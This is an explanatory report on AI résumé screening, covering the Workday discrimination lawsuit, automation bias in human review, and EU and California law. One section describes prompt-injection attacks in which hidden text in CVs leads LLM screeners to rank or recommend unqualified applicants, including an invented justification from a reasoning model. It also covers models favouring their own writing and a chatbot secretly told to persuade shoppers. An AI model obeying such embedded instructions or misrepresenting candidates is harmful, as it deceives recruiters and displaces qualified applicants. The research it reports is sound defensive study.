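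In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani (2022) uses the term outcome homogenization for cases where the same people get bad results from every decision-maker. In tests on standard fairness datasets, sharing training data reliably increased homogenization. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups, so comparing racial groups, or men and women, could miss some of the people every employer rejects.

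The results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks. How they adapted it made a significant difference, so the figure for ten employers that buy one model but set it up differently would probably fall between the extremes of 30% and 6 in a million.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows that employers can also be harmed. If they all switch to the same screening algorithm, their decisions can get worse on average, even in normal conditions and even if the algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces. One reason is that a good candidate overlooked by one employer still has a chance with another that judges separately, but not if every employer uses the same ranking.

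### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known lawsuit over a shared hiring tool is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies using Workday's screening features and has been rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, according to The Deep Dive's *Federal Court Orders Workday to Reveal Employers in AI Hiring Discrimination Case*. Other applicants have joined him, and the lawsuit now alleges discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability.

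The case relies on disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, intentionally or not. The plaintiffs have to identify the practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. Workday denies the claims. A spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* said that Workday's tools don't make hiring decisions, that customers keep full control and that the technology considers only job qualifications.

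Judge Rita Lin's main rulings so far have been about whether and how the case can continue:

- In 2024, she allowed the argument that Workday acts as an "agent" of employers, because they had plausibly handed its software the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. She did not accept that it was an employment agency, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains, and she dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination.
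- In May 2025, she let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join the age claim. Workday had argued that it doesn't recommend anyone. Lin replied that software can participate in a decision even if it can't reject an applicant by itself.
- In June 2026, she allowed claims under California law and a claim that the tools screen people out over signs of illness, such as medical leave. She dismissed one plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*.

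None of these rulings found that Workday's software had discriminated against anyone. The 2025 order required little more than a plausible claim, and its only effect was to have other applicants notified of the case. More than 15,000 people have since joined it.

In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to sue on behalf of everyone in the affected groups, possibly millions of applicants. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, the plaintiffs' experts say that the rejection rate for Black applicants differed from the expected rate by more than 18 standard deviations, and the rate for women by more than 15. They also say that many rejections came quickly, often at night or at weekends.

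Like the index Houston used for its teachers, a number of standard deviations measures the strength of the evidence for a gap, not its size. If employers reject about 95% of applicants and two groups have 10,000 applicants each, the rejection rates must differ by about 5.5 percentage points to reach 18 standard deviations. With a million applicants in each group, a difference of 0.55 points is enough. Even with the smaller gap, one group would lose about a ninth of its successful applications, but neither figure shows that the software caused the gap. A rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests automation, but a system could send one by applying a simple rule about required qualifications, without any AI.

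Workday asked Lin on 10 November 2026 to refuse the request and to break up the existing group of 15,000. If she breaks up the group, its members could still sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's arguments. Two companies built the three features in dispute, and each employer decides whether and how to use them. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI assessed most of the 15,000. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

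Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This makes a long run of rejections weaker evidence that the tool is biased, but it doesn't rule out bias. If a tool cut someone's chance of an interview from 5% to 3%, that person would rarely get an interview from either group of employers.

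Workday says that recruiters and hiring managers make the decisions, so whether they followed its software matters to the case. The company's argument is strong if recruiters open every application and often disagree with the rating. If they rarely look below the top ratings, the software in effect decides who has a chance. Lin has scheduled a hearing on both requests for 9 March 2027.

### Why so little is known about harm in real hiring

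Workday told the court that employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in the period at issue, according to the law blog Labor and Employment Law Insights. Nobody knows how many of those rejections were wrong because of software. A rate of one in a thousand would mean about 1.1 million wrong rejections, and one in a million would mean about 1,100.

To estimate the real number, researchers would need each applicant's rating, a record of whether anyone opened the application, and the final decision. They would also need to know whether the rejected applicants could have done the job, which employers rarely find out. Employers may not have recorded race, age or disability either, and even a lawsuit doesn't always produce this information, as the missing ages in the Workday data show.

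Outsiders usually can't get all the data they need to see who is harmed. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan knew of no external audit of race or gender bias in AI résumé-screening tools, most of which are proprietary. They cited one audit carried out with a vendor's cooperation, which found no adverse impact but relied on assumptions that make the result hard to generalise. Résumés are also difficult to share because they contain so much private information, and an employer that lets researchers look for discrimination may help create evidence against itself.

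Applicants are poorly placed to find evidence of harm. There have been few lawsuits over AI hiring tools, and experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* suggest that many people don't know employers are using AI on them. Those who sue may still not find out, because an employer can win without a court deciding whether it used AI (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026, *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI*). Federal agencies are also less likely to investigate. In April 2025, President Trump directed them to stop using disparate impact in enforcing civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

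Some studies use real applicants. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) tested models on résumés from candidates who had declared their race or gender, so names weren't needed to signal either. The Jobindex study went further and observed recruiters at work, but one of its two researchers works for Jobindex. Firms that share their records with researchers may be unusually confident about what the records contain, so results from these firms could make hiring tools look safer than they are elsewhere.

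## What happens when someone manipulates the recommendation?

If a reviewer usually accepts the system's recommendation, anyone who can change the recommendation can usually change the decision. In the earlier experiments on biased advice, someone secretly controlling the advice would have had about eight times as much influence over the American participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment as over the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's.

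Applicants can tamper with their own résumés to raise their scores. Staff at the employer or the vendor can change a tool's criteria, which affects everyone who applies. Some applicants also have an unplanned advantage because the screening model favors the style of the model that wrote their application, which may be the same model.

### Hidden text in résumés

Screening software typically extracts the text from an applicant's file and gives it to a language model along with the employer's instructions. Because the model receives both as text, it can't reliably distinguish them and may follow an instruction in the résumé, which is called prompt injection. A recruiter who opens the file may see nothing unusual, because the software can extract text that isn't visible on the page. Applicants can also hide ordinary claims, such as skills they don't have. People used this trick before chatbots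 existed, to get past software that searches for keywords.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment software company hireEZ. Their detector flagged 2,030, about 1%. More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained only hidden keywords, experience or credentials. The study's percentages imply that about 140 contained instructions to a model, or one in every 1,400 résumés searched. Black Enterprise's *Job Seekers Use Hidden Resume Prompts To Outsmart AI Screeners* (2026) therefore overstated the finding by reporting that at least 1% contained concealed instructions.

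According to the study's abstract, hidden text has become noticeably more common in the past one to two years, but the dataset with the longest history shows no steady rise. The share there was between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, about 1.2% in 2024 and 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The overall figure of 1% is also uncertain. Manual checks suggested that about 14% of the flagged résumés were false alarms. The researchers found no hidden text in 100 unflagged résumés, but a sample that small could easily contain none even if 1% of all unflagged résumés had hidden text, which would roughly double the total. One of the researchers works for hireEZ, which uses the detectors in its own products.

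Other estimates come from companies that sell hiring services, and they vary widely. The hiring platform Greenhouse estimated that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Star as *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025). The staffing firm ManpowerGroup estimated roughly 10% for the résumés it scans with AI, but told The Independent that the share of all its résumés was probably in the single digits.

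In a Greenhouse survey reported by Fortune (2025), 41% of American job seekers admitted using hidden text. To match Greenhouse's own 1% figure, those people would have to hide text in only about one application in 40, assuming everyone applies equally often. It seems more likely that the respondents weren't typical job seekers or understood the question broadly.

### Does hidden text change the ranking?

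Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, had two models rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job. When all ten had the same experience, adding self-promoting text to one résumé moved that applicant up about four places with DeepSeek-V3.2. With GPT-4o-mini, an older model, the gain was 0.6 to 2.4 places, depending on the text. The benefit shrank as more applicants used the same text, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 it almost disappeared once about 80% did. Until then, honest applicants lose places to those who use the text, which gives them a reason to copy the tactic.

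The researchers conclude that the tactic works less well on average when applicants differ in quality. In a large exception, one of the two texts raised a weaker applicant by an average of 6.5 places with DeepSeek-V3.2, in a group of five stronger and five weaker applicants. If the stronger applicants normally filled the top five places, a weaker one would be eighth on average, so a gain of that size would move that applicant to first or second.

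*Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (Wirth, 2026) examined the explanation a recruiter would see after such an attack. The case study compared the standard version of the Qwen 3 30B model with a reasoning version, which works through a problem in writing before answering. Some researchers had expected reasoning to make models safer, because it gives the models a chance to reject a suspicious instruction.

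Each version read three invented CVs for a data science job in Germany and recommended the best-qualified applicant, who had a doctorate. Wirth then hid instructions in the CV of the least qualified applicant, a business graduate who had worked only as a supermarket cashier, and both versions recommended him instead.

The standard version's letter credited Wirth with technical experience that wasn't in his CV, which a recruiter could discover by comparing the two. The reasoning version's letter said he would fit in best because he was a native German speaker, a claim that is harder to disprove. When Wirth used more complicated and partly absurd instructions, both versions still produced letters praising him, but the reasoning version's letter included a phrase that revealed the manipulation.

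Wirth tested one scenario with one family of models and didn't measure how often the result would recur. No recruiter read the letters, so Wirth's suggestion that a person might agree with them is conjecture. The job required a master's degree or a doctorate, and the applicant had neither, so a quick look at his visible CV should have been enough to reject him. The letter would be more dangerous if the hiring manager read only a summary. One recruiter described a similar habit to Surati and colleagues, saying that people rarely went back to the transcript.

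### Why applicants do it

Some applicants say they hide text because no person would otherwise read their application. Tom Oliver, 23, told the New York Times that he saw nothing wrong with it, since applications weren't going through human review and he only needed a first chance. A recruiter did read his CV, but found the hidden text only after changing the document's formatting, and Oliver didn't get the job. Fame Razak, a consultant in London, argued that if recruitment agencies can use AI to screen CVs, he can respond in kind.

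Their complaint is reasonable where recruiters open only the highly rated applications. But when hidden text moves one applicant up the list, it pushes down another who may be just as qualified, and nobody will read that application either.

It is hard to tell how well the tactic works. One graduate told the New York Times that she got one interview from roughly 60 applications with her normal résumé, then six from roughly 30 after adding hidden text. Chance alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference, but the second set of jobs may have been easier to get. Newspapers are also less likely to feature applicants who tried the trick without success.

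Recruiters cited in Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms* say that hidden text influences neither the software nor the people using it. An HR director quoted in People Matters' *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions* points out that recruiters often read applications in batches and may stop once they have enough suitable people. But if software has ranked the applications, stopping early makes a high ranking more valuable. Applicants also risk getting caught. Natalie Park, a recruiter in North Carolina, told the New York Times that she finds hidden text almost every week and rejects those candidates.

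### Insiders and vendors

Someone who sets a tool's criteria can manipulate its recommendations without hiding anything in a résumé. A manager who wanted a friend to get the job could increase the weight of whatever the friend does best. In the earlier example of two candidates, raising the weight of technical skill from 50% to 70% changed the winner. A vendor could also take money to rank some applicants higher. In both cases, the recruiter would see a normal-looking score.

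The closest experiment with human participants tested shopping rather than hiring. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book and secretly promoted a fifth of the catalogue. When an ordinary search page placed promoted books near the top, 22.4% of participants chose one, about what chance would produce. When a chatbot listed the promoted books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% chose one. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people, 61.2% chose one, and only 22.3% of that group noticed any bias.

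When instructed to conceal its persuasion, the chatbot was less effective, but 40.7% of participants still chose a promoted book and only 14.6% noticed bias. Warning participants and labelling the promoted books didn't significantly reduce the effect. The Joint Research Centre's general warning about discrimination seems to have had just as little effect.

Recruiters may be harder to steer than people choosing a book, because a recruiter can compare an applicant with the job requirements, whereas a choice of book is mostly a matter of taste. Still, the experiment suggests that a persuasive description can matter more than a place at the top of a list. If that holds in hiring, someone who controls the summaries of applicants could have more influence than someone who controls only their order. But order probably matters more to a recruiter with 300 applications than to a shopper, because the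 recruiter may never reach the bottom of the list.

### Models that prefer their own writing

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether applicants gain an advantage by using the same model as the employer. The study used 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots became common. Several models each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé, based on the rest of its contents. Each model was then shown only its own summary and the person's, and chose between them.

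After the researchers adjusted for writing quality, the larger models chose their own summaries more often than a person's, by 67 to 82 percentage points. A gap of 82 points means that the model chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the person's about 9%. Smaller models had a much narrower gap or none. In a separate check, three models chose their own summaries even when human judges considered the person's better.

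The researchers also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Résumés with a summary written by the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those with a human-written one, and the gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. The disadvantage was therefore clearest for people who write their own résumés. It was less consistent for people who use a different model from the employer's. GPT-4o, for example, preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. Telling GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced GPT-4o's preference for its own summaries over human ones from 82 to 61 points, and Llama's from 79 to 30.

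The effect in real hiring is probably smaller, because these models had only two descriptions of the same person to compare. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, tested newer models with more information. Eleven models wrote cover letters for ten jobs, with 50 candidates for each job, and nine of the models scored the applications from 1 to 10. With only the letters to score, the models gave the most favoured writer an average advantage of 0.45 points. With the CVs as well, the largest average advantage was 0.12 points. For comparison, strong candidates scored about 2.25 points higher than moderate ones when the models had only the CVs. Models, like human reviewers, seem easier to sway when they have little other information.

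Models also differed in how much they favoured their own letters. With the CVs included, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own 0.22 points higher, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially no preference. Even a small advantage can matter near a cutoff. In the worst pairing, about 1.8 of every 25 strong candidates lost their places to weaker ones because of which model had written their letters.

Candidates whose letters came from small models that can run on a laptop did worst. Pagan and colleagues assume that applicants without a paid subscription would use these models, but many might use a free online chatbot instead.

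### Would a recruiter notice?

A recruiter probably wouldn't notice that a model was favouring a particular writing style. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers correctly identified 67.3% of human-written posts but only 43.0% of AI-altered ones. Recruiters who distrust polished applications may therefore penalise some people who write well without AI.

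Even if a recruiter could recognise AI writing, they would still need to know that the model had favoured it. Like other biases in close calls, this one would show only across many decisions.

Errors caused by hidden text can be easier to catch than the text itself. If an applicant's summary lists a programming language that the visible CV doesn't mention, the recruiter has a reason to investigate. Comparing the summary with the CV doesn't help when the hidden text only moves one qualified applicant above another in the ranking.

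### From a fooled model to a wrong hire

The experiments on hidden text and self-preference tested models' choices, not recruiters' decisions. Zhang and colleagues counted hidden text in real résumés but didn't test whether it worked. People took part in the experiments on books and LinkedIn posts and judged writing quality in Xu's study, but none of them reviewed a manipulated hiring recommendation.

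A successful attack on a model leads to a wrong hire only if the recruiter then invites the applicant to an interview and the interviewers decide to hire them. Suppose hidden text gives an unqualified applicant a high rating half the time, the recruiter invites 75% of these highly rated applicants, and the interviewers wrongly hire 10% of these interviewees. Of every 1,000 attempts, 375 would lead to an interview and about 38 to a wrong hire.

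The interviews protect the employer from most of the damage, but they come too late to help the applicants who lost their places. If an employer interviews five people and one of them got the interview by manipulating the recommendation, the applicant who would have had that place is rejected, even if the interviewers turn the manipulator down.

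## What makes human review catch errors, and what does the law require?

The easiest way to improve human review is to tell reviewers that the system makes mistakes. An experiment at the University of Graz in Austria suggests that people who read such a warning check more, but it doesn't show that they choose better applicants.

### Warnings and reminders of responsibility

In *Check the box!* (2023), Kupfer and colleagues asked 93 people, nine in ten of them students, to imagine that they worked in HR. Each used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for head of marketing, then five of ten for manager of a psychosocial service branch. They had up to ten minutes per job. In each set of ten, five applicants suited the job better than the rest.

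The researchers planted three errors in each set of ratings. Two applicants had high ratings although they didn't meet an essential requirement, and one had a low rating because the dashboard didn't recognise an academic title. The opening page showed only ratings and a few keywords, so participants had to open the applicants' own pages to find the errors.

The experiment combined three sets of instructions with two ways of showing the ratings (a 3 × 2 design). Some participants read only how the dashboard worked. Others also read that similar systems had made errors and that they should check all relevant information. The rest read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons. Within each group, some saw a single percentage score for each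 applicant, while others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

| Average per participant | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Reminder of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds spent on chat transcripts, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, first job (out of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
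| Suitable applicants chosen, second job (out of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Rating of own decisions (out of 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning significantly increased checking on four of 18 measures, including the first two in the table. It had no significant effect on how many suitable applicants people chose. Every group averaged more than four out of five, compared with 2.5 for choosing at random, so there was little room for improvement. For the second job, the clearest increase in checking was in the time participants spent reading applicants' conversations with a chatbot, but these didn't reveal the planted errors.

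People who read the warning rated their own decisions more highly than people given basic instructions did. The higher ratings may partly reflect the extra checking, since two of the four questions behind them asked whether people had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the assessments unchecked. They could also reflect false confidence.

The reminder of responsibility, a paragraph about data protection law, made people feel more responsible but had no significant effect on their checking or choices. Kupfer and colleagues suggest this is because everyone in an experiment already expects to be judged. They also cite flight simulations by Skitka and colleagues (2000), in which people who were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Holding people accountable may therefore work better than reminding them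 of their responsibility.

Participants who saw a single score spent less time on the opening page than those who saw three ratings, but chose equally well. The researchers recommend avoiding single scores, but this result gives little support for that.

### Why a second analysis seems to disagree

Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, report that neither the warning nor the reminder had a moderating effect. This result almost certainly comes from the same experiment rather than a failed replication, because the number of participants, the dashboard and the planted errors all match, and Kupfer co-wrote both papers.

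The two analyses tested different things. Kupfer and colleagues tested whether a warning makes people check more. Malin and colleagues found that people who spread their attention evenly across applicants made better choices, then tested whether a warning or a reminder changed the strength of that link. Suppose each extra page someone reads improves their accuracy by one percentage point, and a warning leads them to read five more pages. The warning improves their accuracy by five points but doesn't change how much each page helps, so a test for moderation would show no effect.

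Malin and colleagues also found that people who had read the warning searched more. In one of their models, the warning had a significant effect on the quality of people's choices too. But they measured quality differently and counted each person's two tasks as separate observations, which can make a result look more certain than it is.

They also left out the people who most needed a warning. In 31 of the 186 tasks, participants chose without opening any applicant's page, and all 31 selections contained at least one error. Thirteen people opened no pages for either job.

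Participants paid most attention to the applicants at the top of the ranking, so Malin and colleagues recommend showing applicants unranked or in random order. They didn't test this, and a random order would spread attention more fairly only if reviewers read the whole list. If a recruiter opened only the first 20 of 300 randomly ordered applications, chance would decide which applicants were considered.

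### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Another remedy is to have reviewers make their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation. This is a form of cognitive forcing, or design that makes people think before they accept a recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021, cited in Ji, 2026, *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*) found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's suggestions, which also failed to help in the German hiring experiments. Participants in the 2021 study gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

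People who select staff may object less to looking at applicants before they see an automated ranking. In a 2021 study by Langer and colleagues, described by Kupfer and colleagues, participants who saw the ranking first were less satisfied with their decisions, and felt less capable, than those who saw it after looking at the applicants themselves.

Deciding first doesn't guarantee that people will keep a correct answer. The computer science students described earlier answered a database question before consulting a chatbot, and their marks still fell when they revised their answers. Deciding first may also make people cling to a wrong answer when the system is right.

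For an employer, the main drawback of having recruiters judge applications before seeing the AI's ratings is the extra time. At a minute each, a recruiter would need five hours to judge 300 applications, compared with one hour if she read only the 60 that the system rates highest. The employer could instead ask her to judge a random 30 before seeing their ratings, which would take half an hour. Comparing those judgements with her final decisions would also show how often she gives up her own view, which the employer can't learn from ordinary hiring records.

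### Changing the reviewer's job

Reviewers need time to check, but they don't always use it. The 13 people in Graz who never opened an applicant's page had up to ten minutes for each job. The doctors who followed planted errors in the trial in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case. Neither study varied the amount of time, so neither can show how much more people would miss with less.

The case for letting staff override a system without penalty is also indirect. If employers blame staff more for a wrong override than for wrongly following the system, removing that difference should make staff more willing to act on their doubts. But nobody seems to have tested this by giving some recruiters such protection and comparing them with colleagues who lack it. Staff who are free to disagree with a system can still be wrong, as the car parts merchants were when their overrides lost money. An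 employer could record how overrides turn out and judge them by the same standard as decisions to accept the system's recommendations.

In another flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Requiring two people to review a decision, as Uber's procedure for deactivating drivers did, may therefore not prevent over-reliance. In the same study, participants who learned about automation bias in training and were encouraged to verify the system did better than those who were only prompted to verify it.

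Seeing a system make errors may reduce people's reliance on it more than hearing about them. In simulations of industrial process control, people who had seen a system fail during training relied on it less afterwards. Kupfer and colleagues therefore propose that employers occasionally plant errors in a hiring system and point out any that reviewers miss.

Planted errors could also make checking worthwhile. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong. The average risk of error is 2%, so a reviewer who thinks a check is worth the effort only when the risk is above 5% will check none of them. If the employer adds 55 invented applicants with wrong recommendations, the risk rises to about 7%. The reviewer now has a reason to check, if she can't tell which applicants are invented and missing the planted errors matters to her.

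Planting errors would give an employer only a rough estimate of how many errors its reviewers miss. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be from about 39% to 78%. She may also catch invented qualifications but miss a bias that nobody thought to plant. Simulations in other fields support the proposal, but Kupfer and colleagues didn't test it on recruiters.

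Following up a sample of rejected applicants would address selective feedback. In the earlier example, both employers saw 80% of their hires succeed, although one used a good system and the other chose at random. Each rejected 900 people. If each interviewed a random 30 of them, the employer with the good system would expect to find about four good applicants and the other about 24. That difference would be enough to tell the two systems apart, as long as the interviews could identify good applicants. Interviewers might mark down people they know the system rejected, so the employer should not tell them who was rejected. This proposal, too, has not been directly tested in hiring.

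### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act sets special requirements for high-risk systems, which include those used to select staff or assess students. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable those people to "remain aware" of automation bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found little in the drafting history to explain why it names only automation bias. Algorithm aversion can also cause errors, and a provider that tries too hard to make reviewers skeptical could lead them to reject good recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may prefer that mistake because it leaves the decision with a person.

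Laux and Ruschemeier argue that adding a note about automation bias to the instructions isn't enough for a provider to comply with Article 14, because the article requires oversight to be effective. The Graz experiment supports their concern. A warning about errors increased checking on some measures but didn't clearly improve people's choices, and a reminder of their legal duty had no detectable effect on checking or choices.

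The provider has the duty to raise awareness but controls only some of the causes of automation bias. It designs the screen and writes the instructions, while the employer decides how many applications a recruiter has to clear in a day. Article 26 requires employers and other users of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that employers should have to address the causes they control. On that reading, an employer that punishes every override might have trouble claiming that its reviewers have the necessary authority.

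In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) also criticise how the Act divides duties between providers and users. They say it lacks provisions on oversight by organisations and on how long human oversight should last.

It would be hard to prove that automation bias affected a particular decision, because a recruiter who accepts one wrong rejection may have followed the system blindly or made an honest mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine what reviewers had read about the bias and how quickly they made their decisions. Testing each oversight arrangement would provide the most convincing evidence, but they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would require such expensive tests. One way to run such a test would be to plant errors.

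There may be no agreed right answer to test against. Suppose ten women and ten men apply for a job, and the system selects three women and four men for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's. If the provider set a fairness minimum of 80%, the system has failed, but selecting one more woman would make the rates equal. A reviewer might reasonably think such a small difference proves nothing. She must also consider European discrimination law, which relies less on numerical thresholds and more on context.

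The Act has an exception for some systems that would otherwise count as high-risk, including those not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may still defer to such systems, and that providers assess for themselves whether their systems qualify. But the exception is of limited use to companies that sell hiring tools, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles individuals.

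These duties don't apply yet. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### When a person's approval may not count

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises, or to which the person has consented.

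In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an employer to avoid Article 22 by having a recruiter approve each decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplies scores to lenders. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the court asked whether the final decision on a loan rested decisively on the automated score. If so, Article 22 could apply even though someone at the bank had the power to decide otherwise. The Amsterdam rulings on Uber, issued earlier that year, had also considered what reviewers actually did.

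The same reasoning could apply to a hiring tool's score if recruiters reject nearly everyone with a low score without opening the application. An employer's records of which applications recruiters opened and why they disagreed with the system would be better evidence than how often they agreed with it, which couldn't settle the matter alone.

An employer can therefore comply with the AI Act and still break the GDPR. It might teach its recruiters about automation bias and give them authority to override the AI's score, but if they rely on the score anyway, the decision may still count as automated. Laux and Ruschemeier note that it is still unclear how much human involvement is enough.

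### California's law on discipline and dismissal

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers any tool that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation that materially affects people. Houston's teacher scores would probably have met this definition.

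If an employer relies "primarily" on such a tool, it must have a person corroborate the decision. If the employer can't corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the tool and that a person corroborated the output. The employee can then ask for a meaningful description of their own data that the tool used.

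The law's weakness is that it lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the same data that produced it, as well as with personnel files, examples of the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. Checking the same data again may only repeat the software's mistake, as in the example of the driver with the faulty phone. An earlier version, described in an analysis for the California Legislature, required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", but the final law doesn't.

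CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which tracks changes to the bill, shows that lawmakers also removed provisions that would have let workers sue for damages and obtain a copy of their data from the previous 12 months. Enforcement is now up to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, who can seek a penalty of $500 per violation and other remedies, including punitive damages. If a reviewer's time costs $50 an hour, a thorough investigation lasting more than ten hours would cost more than the basic penalty.

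The law doesn't define "primarily", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) predicts that courts will have to deal with the gap. An employer could claim that a score was only one factor, as Houston's school district did. But once someone shows that an employer used a system, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or didn't rely primarily on the system. This could give employers a reason to keep good records of human review. The drafting is inconsistent, though, because the sentence that shifts the burden of proof refers to "disciplinary or deactivation" decisions, while the main duties refer to discipline and termination.

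The law also does not expressly protect a reviewer who refuses to corroborate a score. It prohibits retaliation against employees who use their rights or help enforce the law. That might cover such a reviewer, but a junior employee whose manager wants someone dismissed may not want to test it in court.

The new rules on human review do not protect job applicants. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in October 2025 that would have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). He called the bill too broad and objected that it would require businesses to give notice even when they used harmless tools, Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*. He also said that forthcoming privacy regulations would address some of the same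 issues.

### Can human review make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules like these can do harm, because people often can't do the monitoring the rules expect and their presence can legitimise a flawed system. Malin and colleagues summarise his argument as saying that oversight creates a false sense of safety. Green would instead require agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

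Suppose an employer's current method gets 10% of decisions wrong, and a new system would get 20% wrong. The employer wouldn't normally buy the system. But if managers assume that reviewers will catch three-quarters of its errors, they expect an error rate of 5% and buy it. If the reviewers catch only a quarter, the error rate is 15%, and applicants are worse off than before.

Plenty of evidence shows that reviewers miss errors, but it is less clear how often employers adopt a worse system because they expect a person to correct it. Companies do use human review to defend their systems. Uber told a court that its risk team made the final decisions, and Workday says its customers make them. But these defenses don't show that the companies would have behaved differently without a reviewer to point to.

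Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may rely too much on a system, or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it. They still see good reasons to keep a person involved, one of which is that a person, unlike a machine, can be held responsible. This reason is weak if the reviewer had no real chance to find the error, because the reviewer then takes the blame for the system's mistake, which Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

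Their argument about empathy is more persuasive. They imagine a teacher who notices that a student keeps doing badly. The teacher talks to the student, learns something the system never had information about, such as a learning disability or siblings who need care, and arranges extra time or another form of assessment. The marks may have been accurate, so a reviewer who only checked them would have found nothing to correct.

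Ji thinks the debate, which usually concentrates on the professional using the system, should also consider whether the person affected by the decision has a chance to understand and question it. Human review can provide that chance if the reviewer listens to the person and has the power to change the result. Such a reviewer may be useful even if she would have missed the error on her own.

This answers only part of Green's objection, because an appeal helps only those who make one. Suppose a system wrongly recommends dismissing 100 employees, 20 of them appeal, and reviewers correct 15 of those cases. The other 85 employees still lose their jobs, even though the reviewers corrected most of the cases they saw. Applicants are in a weaker position than employees, since many don't know that software rated them and have no evidence that the rating was wrong.
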